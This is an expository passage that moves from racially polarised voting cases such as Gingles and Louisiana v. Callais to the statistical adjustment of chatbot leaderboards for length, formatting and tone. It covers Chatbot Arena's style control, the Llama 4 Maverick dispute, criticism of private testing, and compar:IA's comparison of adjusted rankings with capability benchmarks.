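Even if the regression is right, and 85% of Black voters and 15% of others support the candidate, the difference between the groups could have several explanations. If the candidate is a Democrat, perhaps 85% of Black voters and 15% of others are Democrats, and everyone votes for their own party. Or perhaps both parties are equally popular with both groups, and voters ignore party when they judge this candidate. Both explanations would produce the same precinct totals.

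Data on each voter's party could help separate the effects of race and party. The gap between Black and white Democrats would range from zero, if party explained all of the racial difference in voting, to 70 points, if it explained none. But the data would not show why most Black voters were Democrats. They might have joined because of the party's record on civil rights, or because of economic views that poorer people of any race tend to share.

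North Carolina and the federal government raised this problem in *Gingles*. They argued that voting is racially polarised only if race is the main cause of voters' choices, and that plaintiffs should have to adjust for factors such as party, income, education, religion and campaign spending. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, rejected this. He wrote that the difference between Black and white voters' choices, "not the reasons for that difference", leaves Black voters with less opportunity.

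Brennan imagined a city with the social conditions of Halifax County, North Carolina, where Black residents had an average income of $10,465 and white residents $19,042. Nearly a third of Black households had no car, compared with a tenth of white ones. Black voters might choose a candidate who promised better public transport, and white voters one who promised better roads. Adjusting for income might then make race appear irrelevant, even though the Black voters' candidate lost every time. These voters would be choosing what serves them best, like the Polish speaker who prefers better Polish.

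Four other justices agreed with part of this. In an opinion by Sandra Day O'Connor, they accepted that other explanations could not rebut statistics offered only to show cohesion and the chances of winning, but thought the reasons for the difference could still matter to the overall judgement. Byron White, the ninth justice, worried about a district where Black voters backed the Democrats but a Republican slate with two Black candidates won. Brennan's definition would count that as polarised voting, and White called it "interest-group politics".

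### The demand to control for party

The Supreme Court took up the question again in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which it decided six to three on 29 April 2026. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but only one of the six congressional districts in its 2022 map had a Black majority. A federal judge found that this map probably violated Section 2, and the state drew a new one with a second majority-Black district. Other voters then sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race. The Court agreed, holding that the state had no sufficient reason to use race because Section 2 had not required the second district.

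Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion keeps the three *Gingles* conditions but changes what plaintiffs must prove. To show bloc voting, they now have to provide "an analysis that controls for party affiliation" and find a racial divide that party cannot explain.

Alito's argument starts from a change in Southern politics. When the Court decided *Gingles*, Democrats dominated the region, and their primary in effect chose the winner. Black and white voters in the same primary, such as Spaulding's, backed different candidates, so party could not explain the difference. Today both parties are strong in the states where most Section 2 cases arise, and race often correlates with party. A map that hurts Black voters may therefore be one that legislators drew to hurt Democrats. The Court ruled in 2019 that federal judges cannot hear complaints about partisan line-drawing, and Alito argued that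 without a control for party, litigants could present such complaints as racial ones.

On this view, a racial divide within a party is useful evidence, but a racial divide between the parties "proves nothing". The plaintiffs who won the earlier Louisiana case had shown that Black and white voters consistently supported different candidates, but they failed the new test because they had not adjusted for party.

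*Gingles* offers some support for Alito's view that party can matter more than race. In Durham County in 1978, a Black Republican named Barns ran for the state senate and got 5% of the Black vote and 17% of the white vote, so Black voters were not supporting every Black candidate. But the county's voters had split sharply by race over Spaulding in the primary, so party was not the whole explanation.

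### Kagan's objection

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that race and party are closely linked, and argued that this is why plaintiffs can rarely meet the new demand. In most places, Black and white voters express their different preferences by voting for different parties. Plaintiffs who have to show polarised preferences must now, she wrote, "remove from the equation . . . polarized voting preferences". In Louisiana, as few as 12% of white voters supported Black voters' preferred candidates in statewide contests, but most of that evidence no longer counts if the divide follows party lines.

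Alito's example of evidence from primaries does not fully answer her objection. If most white voters are Republicans, the results of a Democratic primary let us compare Black Democrats only with the minority of white voters who take part in it. They leave out most of the white voters who defeat the Black voters' candidate in the general election.

Kagan also objected to the new requirement that plaintiffs offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's lawful political goals. Suppose a state has a circular district that is 90% Black and votes Democratic, surrounded by five that are 90% white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new white-majority districts. If it says it wanted six Republican seats, the plaintiffs' map must also produce six, and no such map can include a district where Black Democrats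 are the majority.

The two sides disagree mainly about the purpose of Section 2. Kagan pointed out that Congress amended it in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by proving a discriminatory result, without proving intent. If the result is what matters, plaintiffs need only show that the groups vote differently and that one of them keeps losing. Alito replied that the Court was not demanding proof of intent, only circumstances that strongly suggest it, and that showing such circumstances requires ruling out party as an explanation. Statistics show how hard Alito's requirement is to meet, but they can't settle which reading of the law is right.

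### Why adjustment may not identify the cause

If 95% of 1,000 Black voters are Democrats and 95% of 1,000 white voters are Republicans, any comparison of the races within a party depends on 50 Black Republicans and 50 white Democrats, who may be unusual in other ways. A linear regression would need about five times as many voters to estimate the separate effect of race as precisely as it could if race and party were unrelated. A larger sample can fix the imprecision, but it can't show whether party is a rival explanation or a mediator. If race shapes which party people join, a small racial divide after adjusting for party does not mean that race was unimportant. Votes between model outputs pose the same difficulty when better answers also tend to be longer, or when headings, lists and bold type appear together, because adjustment alone cannot establish which of these features decided the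 vote.

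## Chatbot Arena: adjusting rankings for length, formatting and tone

Under LMSYS's rules, visitors to Chatbot Arena learn the models' names only after voting, but they can see the length, layout and tone of the answers before they vote. Arena's analysts have the prompt and both answers for each vote, so they can count the words, headings and lists in the two answers and estimate how much each difference affected the result.

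By 2024, Chatbot Arena's rankings puzzled even the people who ran it. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in the LMSYS post *Does style matter?* to find out why.

### Length control in AlpacaEval

LMSYS followed a precedent that Dubois and colleagues had set with AlpacaEval, the benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions. To separate length from everything else that sways the judge, they fitted this equation to its choices:

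log-odds that model *m* beats baseline *b* = (θ_*m* − θ_*b*) + φ_*m* × tanh(*d*) + (ψ_*m* − ψ_*b*) × δ_*x*

Here θ is a model's strength, and *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so going from a long answer to a very long one has little effect. φ_*m* measures how much length affects the judgment of model *m*. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction *x*. Setting *d* to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

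The correction helped models that give short answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

If a model's worst answers are also its shortest, a regression like this can wrongly attribute their failures to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore put a weak penalty on φ, so that the strength term explains poor performance first and the length term explains only the rest.

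They also compared the benchmark's ranking with Arena's. Correcting for length raised the correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this was a real improvement is not strong (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length even more than people do. This is a weaker result than showing that the corrected ranking is closer to quality.

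### The regression for Arena

Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model. One is length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The others are the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For answers from models A and B,

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

where β is a model's strength with style held fixed, each γ is the pull of one feature on voters, and each *z* is the difference between the two answers in that feature:

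*z* = normalised [(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)]

Dividing by the two answers' combined length makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena estimates one for all models.

Each model has its own strength coefficient β, which can absorb the average advantage a model gets from writing long answers. The estimate of γ₁ therefore comes mostly from variation between prompts, that is, from whether A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long. The regression then applies γ₁ to the average difference in length between the two models. If a model sometimes refuses a request in two lines and loses, those votes raise the estimate of γ₁ even if nobody likes length for its own sake. The higher estimate then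 lowers the scores of models that usually write more.

### Which models moved in 2024

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in this table, so the ranks are useful only as evidence about the method. Models with the same rank are tied.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
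| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In the full ranking, the two small models fell and the two Claude models rose, as LMSYS had suspected. The same happened on hard prompts, though some of them moved fewer places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first on hard prompts, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but it stayed sixth in the full ranking and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

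Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for lists and bold type rose to 0.111 and 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more of both, so much of the apparent preference for lists came from a preference for longer answers.

How far a model moves in the adjusted ranking depends on the size of the coefficient, how much the model's style differs from its rivals', and how close their scores are. A large coefficient for length therefore doesn't mean that length explains every model's movement. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length and eight when it controlled for formatting.

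### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the adjustment. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
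|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Voters slightly rewarded a warm tone but did not reward emoji. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a drier tone, rose. The coefficient for a very positive tone increased to 0.042 when the regression included only emoji and tone, so some of the apparent reward for warmth is due to length and formatting.

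The raw win rates look more dramatic, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates aren't adjusted for answer length or for which model wrote each answer. The "negative" class also includes slightly dismissive replies, which may have lost because they were unhelpful.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. Harshness is part of the quality of an answer to such a prompt, so it is wrong to adjust those votes for tone as if tone were separate from quality.

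### How much length is worth

LMSYS did not define "normalised" in its formula, but the word usually means divided by the standard deviation. If so, the 2025 length coefficient of 0.2381 is the change in logits when one answer is longer by one standard deviation of the relative difference. The longer answer's odds of winning then go up by 27% (*e*^0.2381 = 1.27), so between two otherwise equal models it would win about 56% of the time. On the rating scale, the effect is about 41 points (0.2381 × 174).

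The number of extra words this takes depends on how much lengths vary. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, it would be the difference between a 650-token answer and a 350-token one.

Forty-one points is more than the gap between the first and tenth models in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, when they had 1527 and 1501 points according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of Arena's scores. If voters still favored length as strongly and nobody corrected for it, a model could make up those 26 points with a consistent length advantage of less than two thirds of a standard deviation.

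Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) finds that longer answers also win more often on a rival leaderboard, which occasionally asks users of a chat application to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Such a correction is fair if the longer answers won because of padding, but not if they won because users needed the extra text. Suppose model A leads model B by 21 points, and its answers are half a standard deviation longer on average. The adjustment removes about 21 points, so the two models tie even if the extra text was useful.

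LMSYS called length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues called it a mediator whose effect they wanted to remove. Their adjustments use much the same arithmetic, and LMSYS conceded that the definition of a confounder "is to some extent up to our interpretation".

Scale AI also adjusted for loading time. Voters favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. If the extra time went into better reasoning, the adjustment penalised the model for work that improved its answers. Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts.

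Determining which explanation is right for a given model requires a measure other than the votes, such as the capability tests that researchers have compared with votes from compar:IA, or accuracy scores for the answers in Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental model that fell in the rankings under sentiment control had caused a dispute that same month. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked near the top of Arena, but it was not the version Meta released to the public. In a statement on 8 April, Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and added the public version, which ranked far lower.

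The same contrast appears in later data. The experimental version of Maverick still came ninth in a plain Bradley–Terry ranking of votes from the spring and summer of 2025. That ranking is an example in *Arena-Rank*, from LMArena (as the site was then called). In September 2025, the released version shared last place among 13 models on Scale AI's leaderboard.

Charm probably explains part of the gap between the two versions, since the experimental version dropped in the rankings once Chen and colleagues held length, formatting, emoji and tone fixed. But Meta may have changed more than the style of the answers. Tuning a model for conversation can also make it better at working out what a user wants, which counts as quality here. A cleaner test would compare both versions on the same prompts, with style held fixed and an independent check of correctness.

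### The criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated on Arena's scores. At the end of April 2025, researchers from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large developers by letting them test many private versions of a model and release the one that did best without disclosing the others.

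The simplest objection to this practice is that each score includes some luck, and the highest of many scores probably includes a lot of it. The critics' simulation suggested that private testing could add 100 points or more. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It said its own analysis showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

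A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes for each version, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high.

Fresh votes remove an advantage that came from luck, but if one of the 50 versions writes longer and warmer answers and raters reliably prefer it, its advantage will last however many people vote. Arena replied that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". This follows only if everything that wins votes is an improvement, an assumption that Arena built its own style control to relax.

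Access to data raises a similar worry, because a developer that sees what Arena's visitors ask and choose can train a model to suit them. The critics reported a gain of 112% from training on Arena data. Arena objected that the critics had measured this gain on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. That objection to the figure is fair, but it leaves open how much the same training would raise a model's score with human voters.

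Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy since 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several versions in private. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will launch, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule would have caught the Maverick substitution, but it doesn't stop a company from tuning its public model to the same tastes.

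### Recognising a model by its style

Voters may sometimes be able to tell which model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, found that software can identify the model from the text of an anonymous answer. A casual user is unlikely to do as well, but regular users of one chatbot may recognise its style, such as a common opening phrase or a way of closing with a question. If they vote for it out of loyalty, brand affinity influences the vote despite the blinding.

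According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site also uses an AI classifier to look for prompts meant to make a model identify itself, such as "What is your name?", and discards those conversations. They account for less than 4% of votes. The filter doesn't remove votes from visitors who ask an ordinary question and recognise the model from its reply.

Style control adjusts only for the features it counts. A model's vocabulary, humour and turns of phrase still affect its estimated strength, as does any loyalty they attract. Nobody can tell from the votes how large this effect is. Arena could find out by asking a sample of visitors to guess the models before it reveals them, then comparing the votes of those who guessed right with those of the rest.

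There are signs that some form of familiarity affects the results. When visitors continue a conversation after voting, Arena gives the winning answer to two newly drawn models as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that two Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. In May 2026 Arena found a similar advantage in a new set of votes, this time for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier answers, and added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to adjust for it. Voters may like a conversation to continue in the same voice, or models may work better from text that resembles their own, in which case their answers would actually be better in that setting. The correction makes sense either way, because the advantage depends on which model happened to write the earlier answers.

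### Style control now, and the missing experiment

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its guide to its historical data. The style-controlled version is the default view of the text ranking. The code is public in LMArena's Arena-Rank package, which treats style control as one case of a general method for adding features of a comparison to the ranking. The historical data has no separate ranking with sentiment control.

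The same style coefficients don't suit every use. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style affected votes on web search differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made plain Bradley–Terry the default for search while it studied the difference. For ordinary text, it found the style coefficients fairly stable in the data it reviewed that summer.

Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models based on millions of its users' preferences to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. Any preference for longer answers in those votes could carry over into the reward models' scores unless Arena corrects for it there as well.

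In 2024, LMSYS acknowledged the main weakness of its method, which is that the analysis is "still observational" and something unmeasured could make an answer both longer and better. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps adds length and may also lead to the right answer. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be good.

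LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Formatting would be easier to test, because the site could show some visitors the same words without the headings and bold type. Since March 2026, Arena has experimented on its visitors' sessions by turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. But its leaderboard changelog, from July 2025 to 26 October 2026, lists no trial that randomly varies the style of answers.

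## Compar:IA: testing whether the adjusted ranking is closer to capability

LMSYS and Scale AI showed that adjusting for style changes a ranking, but they did not show whether the new ranking is better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this in *What Wins a Vote?* on compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. They adjusted its ranking for formatting, length and language, then compared the raw and adjusted versions with the models' scores on outside benchmarks.

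### The arena and its votes

France's Ministry of Culture and its interministerial digital directorate opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024. Visitors vote blind, as on Arena, and can continue the conversation for several turns before voting. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French, according to *compar:IA*.

The Compar:IA arena published its first ranking in November 2025. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. The AI school aivancity objected that such a ranking reflects fluency and writing style more than accuracy. Compar:IA now adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default. Zilinskas works for the arena, so the study is partly the arena's check on its own default setting.

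The data come from the arena's July 2026 release. Zilinskas and colleagues kept only French conversations, dropped ties and used the last decisive vote in each conversation, which left 137,293 votes. Their rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 votes.

In 11.2% of these conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so the saved record includes answers that could not have influenced the vote. Zilinskas and colleagues measured only the text before the vote. They also removed any marked reasoning that a model wrote before its final answer.

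They then counted five kinds of formatting (bold, lists, headings, code blocks and emoji), measured length in tokens, and calculated several language features, such as readability and variety of vocabulary. They put these into a Bradley–Terry regression like the one LMSYS used for style control. But LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference, so the sizes of the coefficients can't be compared between the two studies.

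### Why the figure for bold text keeps changing

The apparent reward for bold text depends on what else is in the regression.

| What the regression adjusts for | Change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation more bold text |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | +27.0% |
| Model and other formatting | +19.0% |
| Model, other formatting, length and language | +11.0% |
| Other formatting, length and language, but not the model | +29.1% |

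Between two equally strong models, 11% higher odds of winning mean a win rate of 52.6% instead of 50%. Some answers lack a language measure, so the regressions with language features use 127,092 votes. On those votes, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and 11.0% higher odds after length and language were added.

The figure falls because features that occur together share credit. Suppose, as an invented example, that one standard deviation more bold text is worth 0.10 logits to voters, that one standard deviation more headings is worth the same, and that the two have a correlation *r* of 0.6. A regression that includes only bold text gives approximately

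bold alone = effect of bold + *r* × effect of headings = 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16

Headings fitted alone would also get a coefficient of 0.16. With both headings and bold text in the regression, each gets 0.10, although the voters' preferences are the same. If voters cared only about bold text, headings fitted alone would still get 0.06.

The real estimates follow this pattern. When the model includes all five formatting features, the estimate for headings drops from 22.3% to 9.1% and the estimate for lists from 16.8% to 6.6%. After Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language, the estimate for lists was 1.7% and no longer statistically different from zero.

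Fitting the features together can still attribute an effect to the wrong one. Voters may respond to something the regression omits, such as how well organised an answer looks. Bold text, headings and lists would all be imperfect signs of this, and the regression would attribute most of the effect to whichever tracked it best, even if voters cared about none of them separately. The 11.0% for bold text remains after these adjustments, and adjusting for another feature could lower it again.

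The last row of the table shows how much of the pattern comes from differences between models. Models that use a lot of bold text also tend to win. If the regression doesn't include a separate strength for each model, the estimated effect of bold text also includes the effect of whatever else those models do well.

Averages across all prompts hide some differences between tasks. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding requests and 6.1% lower odds in writing requests, as one would expect if voters judge whether the format suits the request. These figures are only suggestive, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with keyword rules they had not validated, and about a third of the prompts fell into "other".

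### Length and vocabulary

In the full regression, one standard deviation more length raises the odds of winning by 8.3%. LMSYS found length far more important than any kind of formatting. The effect may look small here because the regression also includes the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Long texts reuse common words, so the ratio falls as answers get longer and partly measures length too. Its coefficient is −26.3%. Before Zilinskas and colleagues added the language features, length had the largest coefficient of all.

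Length also seems to matter more when answers are short. Among shorter answers, a one standard deviation difference in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred, compared with 6.3% among longer ones.

A second measure of vocabulary, the moving-average type-token ratio, avoids the overlap with length. It calculates the ratio within each stretch of 50 words and averages the results, so long answers aren't penalised for their length. One standard deviation more variety on this measure went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, the largest positive association in the full regression. The measure has almost no correlation with length (0.05), so the regression can largely separate the two.

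This result held up when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the measure. Leaving out common function words such as articles and prepositions gave 11.7%, and leaving out capitalised words, to exclude most names, gave 13.3%. It is less clear what voters are rewarding. Repetition is a fault and lowers the score, but precise technical terms raise it, and ornate writing that adds nothing could too.

Together, these features predict individual votes only weakly. The regression correctly predicts the winner 63.5% of the time with formatting alone and 64.2% with length and language added.

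### Single-turn and multi-turn conversations

About 11% of the votes came after at least two turns of conversation. In the regression with formatting only, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in single-turn conversations and 7.4% in longer ones. With length and language included, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The figure for vocabulary variety differed little between single-turn and longer conversations, at 16.2% and 13.7%.

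Users decided for themselves whether to continue, so the contrast does not show that people stop noticing layout as they get to know a model. A person who wants one fact may choose the answer that is easiest to scan and leave, while a person drafting a letter over five turns needs something else from the start. Users may also continue because of how good or bad the first answers were. Zilinskas and colleagues let the effect of formatting vary by subject, and the contrast stayed almost the same, but that does not account for the user's purpose or the quality of earlier answers.

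The way they counted formatting may also contribute. They totalled it across every answer up to the vote, so ten extra bold passages could all be in one answer in a short conversation but spread over several in a long one. Each passage could have a weaker link with the vote in the long conversation, even if readers cared just as much about layout.

### Which models move

Adjusting for formatting alone leaves the ratings broadly similar (correlation 0.985 with the raw ratings). The full adjustment has a larger effect, moving 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and GPT-5.3 rises 43. Two Mistral models that use heavy formatting fall more than 30 places.

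Changes on the public leaderboard, which uses its own adjustment and different data, were just as large. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these positions on 27 July 2026. The last column gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 | No match |
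| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 | No match |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 | No match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 | 140.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 | 154.9 |

The adjusted ranking is more believable to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium, but that expectation comes from other evaluations and general reputation, so it is weak evidence that the adjustment works. The two models with index scores are evidence against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a much higher index score than Gemini 2.5 Flash but ranks below it on both lists, and the adjustment widens the gap from 10 places to 15.

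### Comparing the rankings with outside benchmarks

A fairer test uses every model with a known score. Zilinskas and colleagues produced three rankings from the same 127,092 votes: one raw, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for formatting, length and language. They compared each ranking with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. They included only models whose exact version they could match, and only benchmarks with at least ten matched models.

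They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. To see how much the results depended on which models happened to match, they redrew the matched models at random 10,000 times and calculated a 95% interval for the change.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted | Change from formatting adjustment (95% interval) |
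|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
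| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

If the adjustment had removed a bias that hid the models' capability, these correlations should have gone up. With formatting control, all seven went down, but every interval includes zero, so the falls could be due to chance.

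The seven rows aren't independent, so a fall in all seven is weaker evidence than it may seem. The same three rankings appear in every row, as do many of the same models, and a model that is good at science questions is often good at mathematics. If the rows were independent and a rise was as likely as a fall, all seven would fall only once in 128 times.

The rows with more models are the most informative. On the Epoch index, the interval for formatting control includes a rise of at most 0.054, so formatting control is unlikely to have made the ranking much more accurate by that measure. The full adjustment looks worse, with a fall of 0.081 (interval −0.199 to +0.005). It did better than the raw ranking only on Aider Polyglot, which has ten matched models.

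Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French rankings with four versions of LMArena's. Formatting control brought them slightly closer in all four cases, by 0.008 to 0.072, although the intervals for these changes also include zero. Dubois and colleagues had used closer agreement with Arena to support their length correction for AlpacaEval. In the French data, formatting control moved the ranking towards LMArena's but not towards the capability benchmarks, so agreement with an arena is a poor substitute for an independent test.

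### Removing bias or removing quality

These results fit both explanations that LMSYS left open. The adjustment may remove a bias towards well-formatted answers, or it may remove part of what makes the better models' answers better.

Models with higher raw ratings use more formatting. The correlation between a model's rating and its average use of bold text, lists and headings is 0.60, and it is still 0.46 after the adjustment. Both explanations predict this, and the ratings come from the same votes that need explaining. The link between bold text and winning is also stronger among low-rated models (+20.3%) than among top-rated ones (+13.5%). Weaker models might rely more on presentation to win, but the votes themselves determine which models count as weak.

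Research on learning gives some support to the idea that formatting is part of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read or watched. However, those people were studying one set of materials rather than choosing between two answers.

Even a large change in the benchmark correlations would not show whether the adjusted ranking is closer to capability. Suppose the companies with the most capable models also train them to use more bold text, and that the bold text is only decoration. Formatting would then predict capability, and removing its influence could lower the correlation with benchmarks even though it removed only bias. Or suppose clear layout makes everyday answers more useful but does not improve a model's score in mathematics. Removing its influence could then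 raise the correlation while making the ranking a worse guide to how well models answer ordinary requests. The benchmarks are independent of the votes, but most of the seven test science, mathematics or programming, and many of compar:IA's visitors ask about other things.

Other arenas have been less cautious. DataChef, which operates a Dutch-language arena, says in *How We Rank AI Models in Dutch* that style control "mathematically separates" the effect of formatting from the quality signal. The French results do not support that description.

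### What the data leave out

Compar:IA requires no accounts, and its data don't show which votes came from the same person. Someone who votes 50 times counts as 50 independent voters, so the intervals around the style coefficients are probably too narrow. Teachers also use the site in class, and pupils who discuss two answers before voting may influence one another. Resampling the votes by week instead of one at a time gave similar intervals, but it cannot correct for repeat voters. The site also doesn't record age, education or location, which rules out comparing groups of voters, a method that helped researchers study Eurovision.

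Users chose which two models to compare in 19% of the votes. They weren't told which model wrote which answer, but knowing the two candidates would make it easier to guess, and brand loyalty could then affect the vote. When Zilinskas and colleagues used only randomly chosen pairs, the figures for bold text (+12.4%) and vocabulary variety (+16.0%) were close to those for the full data, so the votes on user-chosen pairs do not explain the main results.

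A more serious gap is that the benchmark comparison covers at most 38 of the 116 models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved so far on the public leaderboard, were not matched to the Epoch index. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives the May 2025 predecessor of Mistral Medium 2508 a score of 133, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that second place overstated the capability of Mistral Medium 2508. But the newer model may have improved, and Zilinskas and colleagues did not use one release's score for another.

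Models with exactly the same name may still differ between the arena and a benchmark. *compar:IA* warns that some companies that run models for the arena may use compressed versions without disclosing it, and that open models at first lacked the default instructions that proprietary models usually have. A model could therefore have done worse in the arena than on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to voters' tastes.

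### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and to explain that the adjustment may remove some real differences in quality. Readers could then see how much a model's position depends on presentation. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is fourth in both rankings, while GPT-5.3 is first in one and 47th in the other.

They also warn that rankings create incentives. If developers train models to win arena votes, a raw ranking could encourage them to add bold text whether or not it helps the reader. An adjusted ranking weakens that incentive, which is a reason to publish it even without proof that it measures capability better. But the adjustment could also discourage useful formatting, since developers would get little credit for improving a model's layout.

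## A choice model of Arena votes that includes accuracy

Zilinskas and colleagues tested rankings against benchmarks, which measure a model's average capability. But voters judge single answers, and a strong model sometimes gives a wrong one. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, scored the accuracy of both answers in 128,317 English-language Arena votes, then estimated how much accuracy affects votes compared with length, formatting and tone. Differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in these scores, so benchmark results would have been a poor substitute for scoring each answer.

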